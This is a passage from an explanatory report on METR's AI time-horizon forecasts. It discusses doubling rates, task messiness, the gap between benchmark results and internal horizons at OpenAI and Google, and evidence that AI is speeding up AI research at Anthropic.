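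METR's own forecasts were similar. On the long-run trend, its central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. That is a few months later than the simple calculation because METR started from the fitted line, which was below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. On the 2024–2025 trend, METR put a 50% probability on 2027 through early 2028. The intervals account for noise in the data, but not for the chance that the trend changes or that the tasks are a poor guide to real work, which METR thought were the larger uncertainties.

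METR chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. The forecast is still limited to software tasks and a 50% success rate.

### Why the doubling time matters more than the starting level

The time needed to reach a target horizon H from a current horizon h, with doubling time D, is

time = D · log₂(H / h)

The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, D, than to the starting horizon, h, because D multiplies the whole expression while h is inside a logarithm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have to have been just over one minute, instead of 59 minutes, to move the forecast based on four-month doubling from August 2027 to June 2029.

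The starting level matters more as the target gets closer. The next table repeats the calculation starting from Claude Opus 4.6's February 2026 horizon and from both ends of its interval.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to one month | Date at 212 days each | Date at 120 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 7.4 | June 2029 | August 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours (low end) | 5.0 | December 2028 | September 2027 |
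| Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| Opus 4.6, 66 hours (high end) | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

With a starting horizon of 12 hours, the choice of doubling rate shifts the projected date by slightly less than a year. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon shifts it by 14 months, even with the doubling time fixed at 120 days. The starting horizon therefore became important at about the time METR could no longer measure it with its tasks.

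Reaching a success rate above 50% on long tasks would take longer. METR found that 80% horizons double at almost the same rate as 50% horizons but are about a fifth as long. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the 80% horizon would reach one month in March 2028 at the faster rate and August 2030 at the slower one. If the slope of METR's curve stayed near 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one month would have a 99% horizon of only about 1.7 hours. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks.

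### Cotra's forecast and the splitting of long projects

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate in case growth had sped up.

By 5 March, Cotra was forecasting a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, a seven-month doubling time would give about 35 hours by the end of December, and a four-month doubling time about 80. Cotra's forecast therefore implied doubling slightly faster than every four months. The forecast was for tasks like METR's. Cotra thought agents could already do more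 than 100 hours' worth of human work on some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler.

Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense for such long tasks. It is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work is a little easier to divide, and a month's work often goes better when someone writes a plan and assigns the parts to different people. Very few year-long projects are a single chain of dependent steps. If that holds generally, AIs that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some managing and others doing the parts.

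METR does not count work as one long task if people can trivially split it up, so there may be few true month-long software tasks left to measure. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the calendar time a large team would need instead.

The shortcut has limited benefit because "consistently" implies a success rate above 50%. With a slope near 1, an 80% horizon of 80 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 320 hours, which is well over a month of work. Splitting would therefore do more to hasten the automation of projects that take many months or years than of month-long ones. Cotra thinks splitting probably won't fully work even for the longer projects, because people rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient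 enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, so Cotra expects splitting to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

### From METR's tasks to real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. A program scores them, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, no other people are involved, and a single mistake rarely makes the agent fail. To see how much this matters, METR checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features of messy work and gave it a point for each one it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

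On HCAST tasks, each extra messiness point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Four extra points would therefore turn a 50% chance into about 18%. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, that drop is equivalent to a horizon almost five times shorter, or about nine months of progress at the four-month rate. Extending the line to research papers would give a success rate close to zero, but a straight line fitted to tidier tasks isn't reliable that far beyond them.

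AI success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points over the period METR studied, whether the tasks were messier or tidier. This is the best evidence in METR's data that messiness delays automation by a fixed amount rather than slowing the trend. But these tasks were fairly short and in the lower half of the messiness scale, and METR said it could not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work software engineers do in their jobs.

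Familiarity with a project also seems to matter, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues in METR's own code. METR also gave five such issues to GPT-4o, o1 and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results were consistent with what METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than what the curves predicted from the maintainers' times. If the same ratios held for long work, a task that takes a contractor one month would take a maintainer only 9 to 33 hours. The ratios probably shrink over a month, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once. Five issues are also too few to give a reliable ratio.

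For these reasons METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and maths, where a program can easily check the answer. It cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

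### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle real research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

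Naam extrapolated the long horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale; METR did not measure them. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far above the 16 hours at which METR's estimates on TH1.1 become unreliable. Naam lists the choice of index as one of three objections to the argument. The objection is fair, but the conversion from index scores to horizons would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the gap.

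Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with OpenAI's and Google's own work. It does little to explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models for those.

The third objection, that some of the internal tasks were impossible, matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, for example because of a missing file or a flawed idea, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope near 1, this alone would make the measured 80% horizon about four times shorter.

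OpenAI's figures do suggest that success rates fall unusually slowly as tasks get longer. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, if both figures describe the same work. On METR's tasks the ratio is four or five. The gap between benchmark and workplace horizons would therefore be more like 12 to 15 times at 50% success, rather than 33. Results also varied widely by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

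A shallow curve also helps reconcile these results with OpenAI's more confident statements. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent with the curve above would finish about a fifth of three-day tasks, so it could do some of them, but not reliably enough to work unsupervised. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with a different subtitle, described the agents' performance as uneven.

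Cost could become a limit too. In METR's March 2025 tests, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged at about $144 an hour. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which at METR's rate would pay for about 160 hours of an engineer's time.

How much Naam's gap changes the forecast depends on whether it is growing. If performance on real work improved as fast as on the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, a long horizon on METR's tasks would become a less and less reliable guide to performance in the workplace. But four months is only one doubling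 at the faster rate, and the internal tasks were probably changing. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so success rates could stay flat even as the agents improved.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update addresses part of this problem with judgment tasks that METR chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though accounts differ on whether some were borderline useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

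These results matter particularly for long tasks, because someone who spends a month on a project has to decide what is worth doing and notice when a plan has stopped making sense. It may be weeks before anyone can tell whether those decisions were good, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm or hard to define. Two tasks can show that a weakness exists, but not how fast it is shrinking. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

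### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also be faster than the extrapolation predicts. In March 2025, METR thought AI would likely automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring one-month horizons sooner. Limits on computing power would delay them. Horizons probably reached tens of hours during 2026, and METR's staff spent August to October of that year at Anthropic looking for such a speedup.

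METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled applies only to well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers can easily miss that limit in summaries such as AP's (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. The baseline is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, when time horizons were doubling about every four months, faster than the long-run trend of seven. If horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double about every two months.

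The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

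A simpler reading is that Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue the faster growth. But in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although it was automating some parts. The effect may therefore be specific to Anthropic, or the companies may be measuring different things.

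Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

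A doubled rate would change the one-month forecast less than it would have in 2025, because fewer doublings remain. A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take eight months at the four-month rate and four months at twice that rate. Both estimates are for well-specified software tasks, and METR's assessment gives no comparable estimate for work that depends on judgment.
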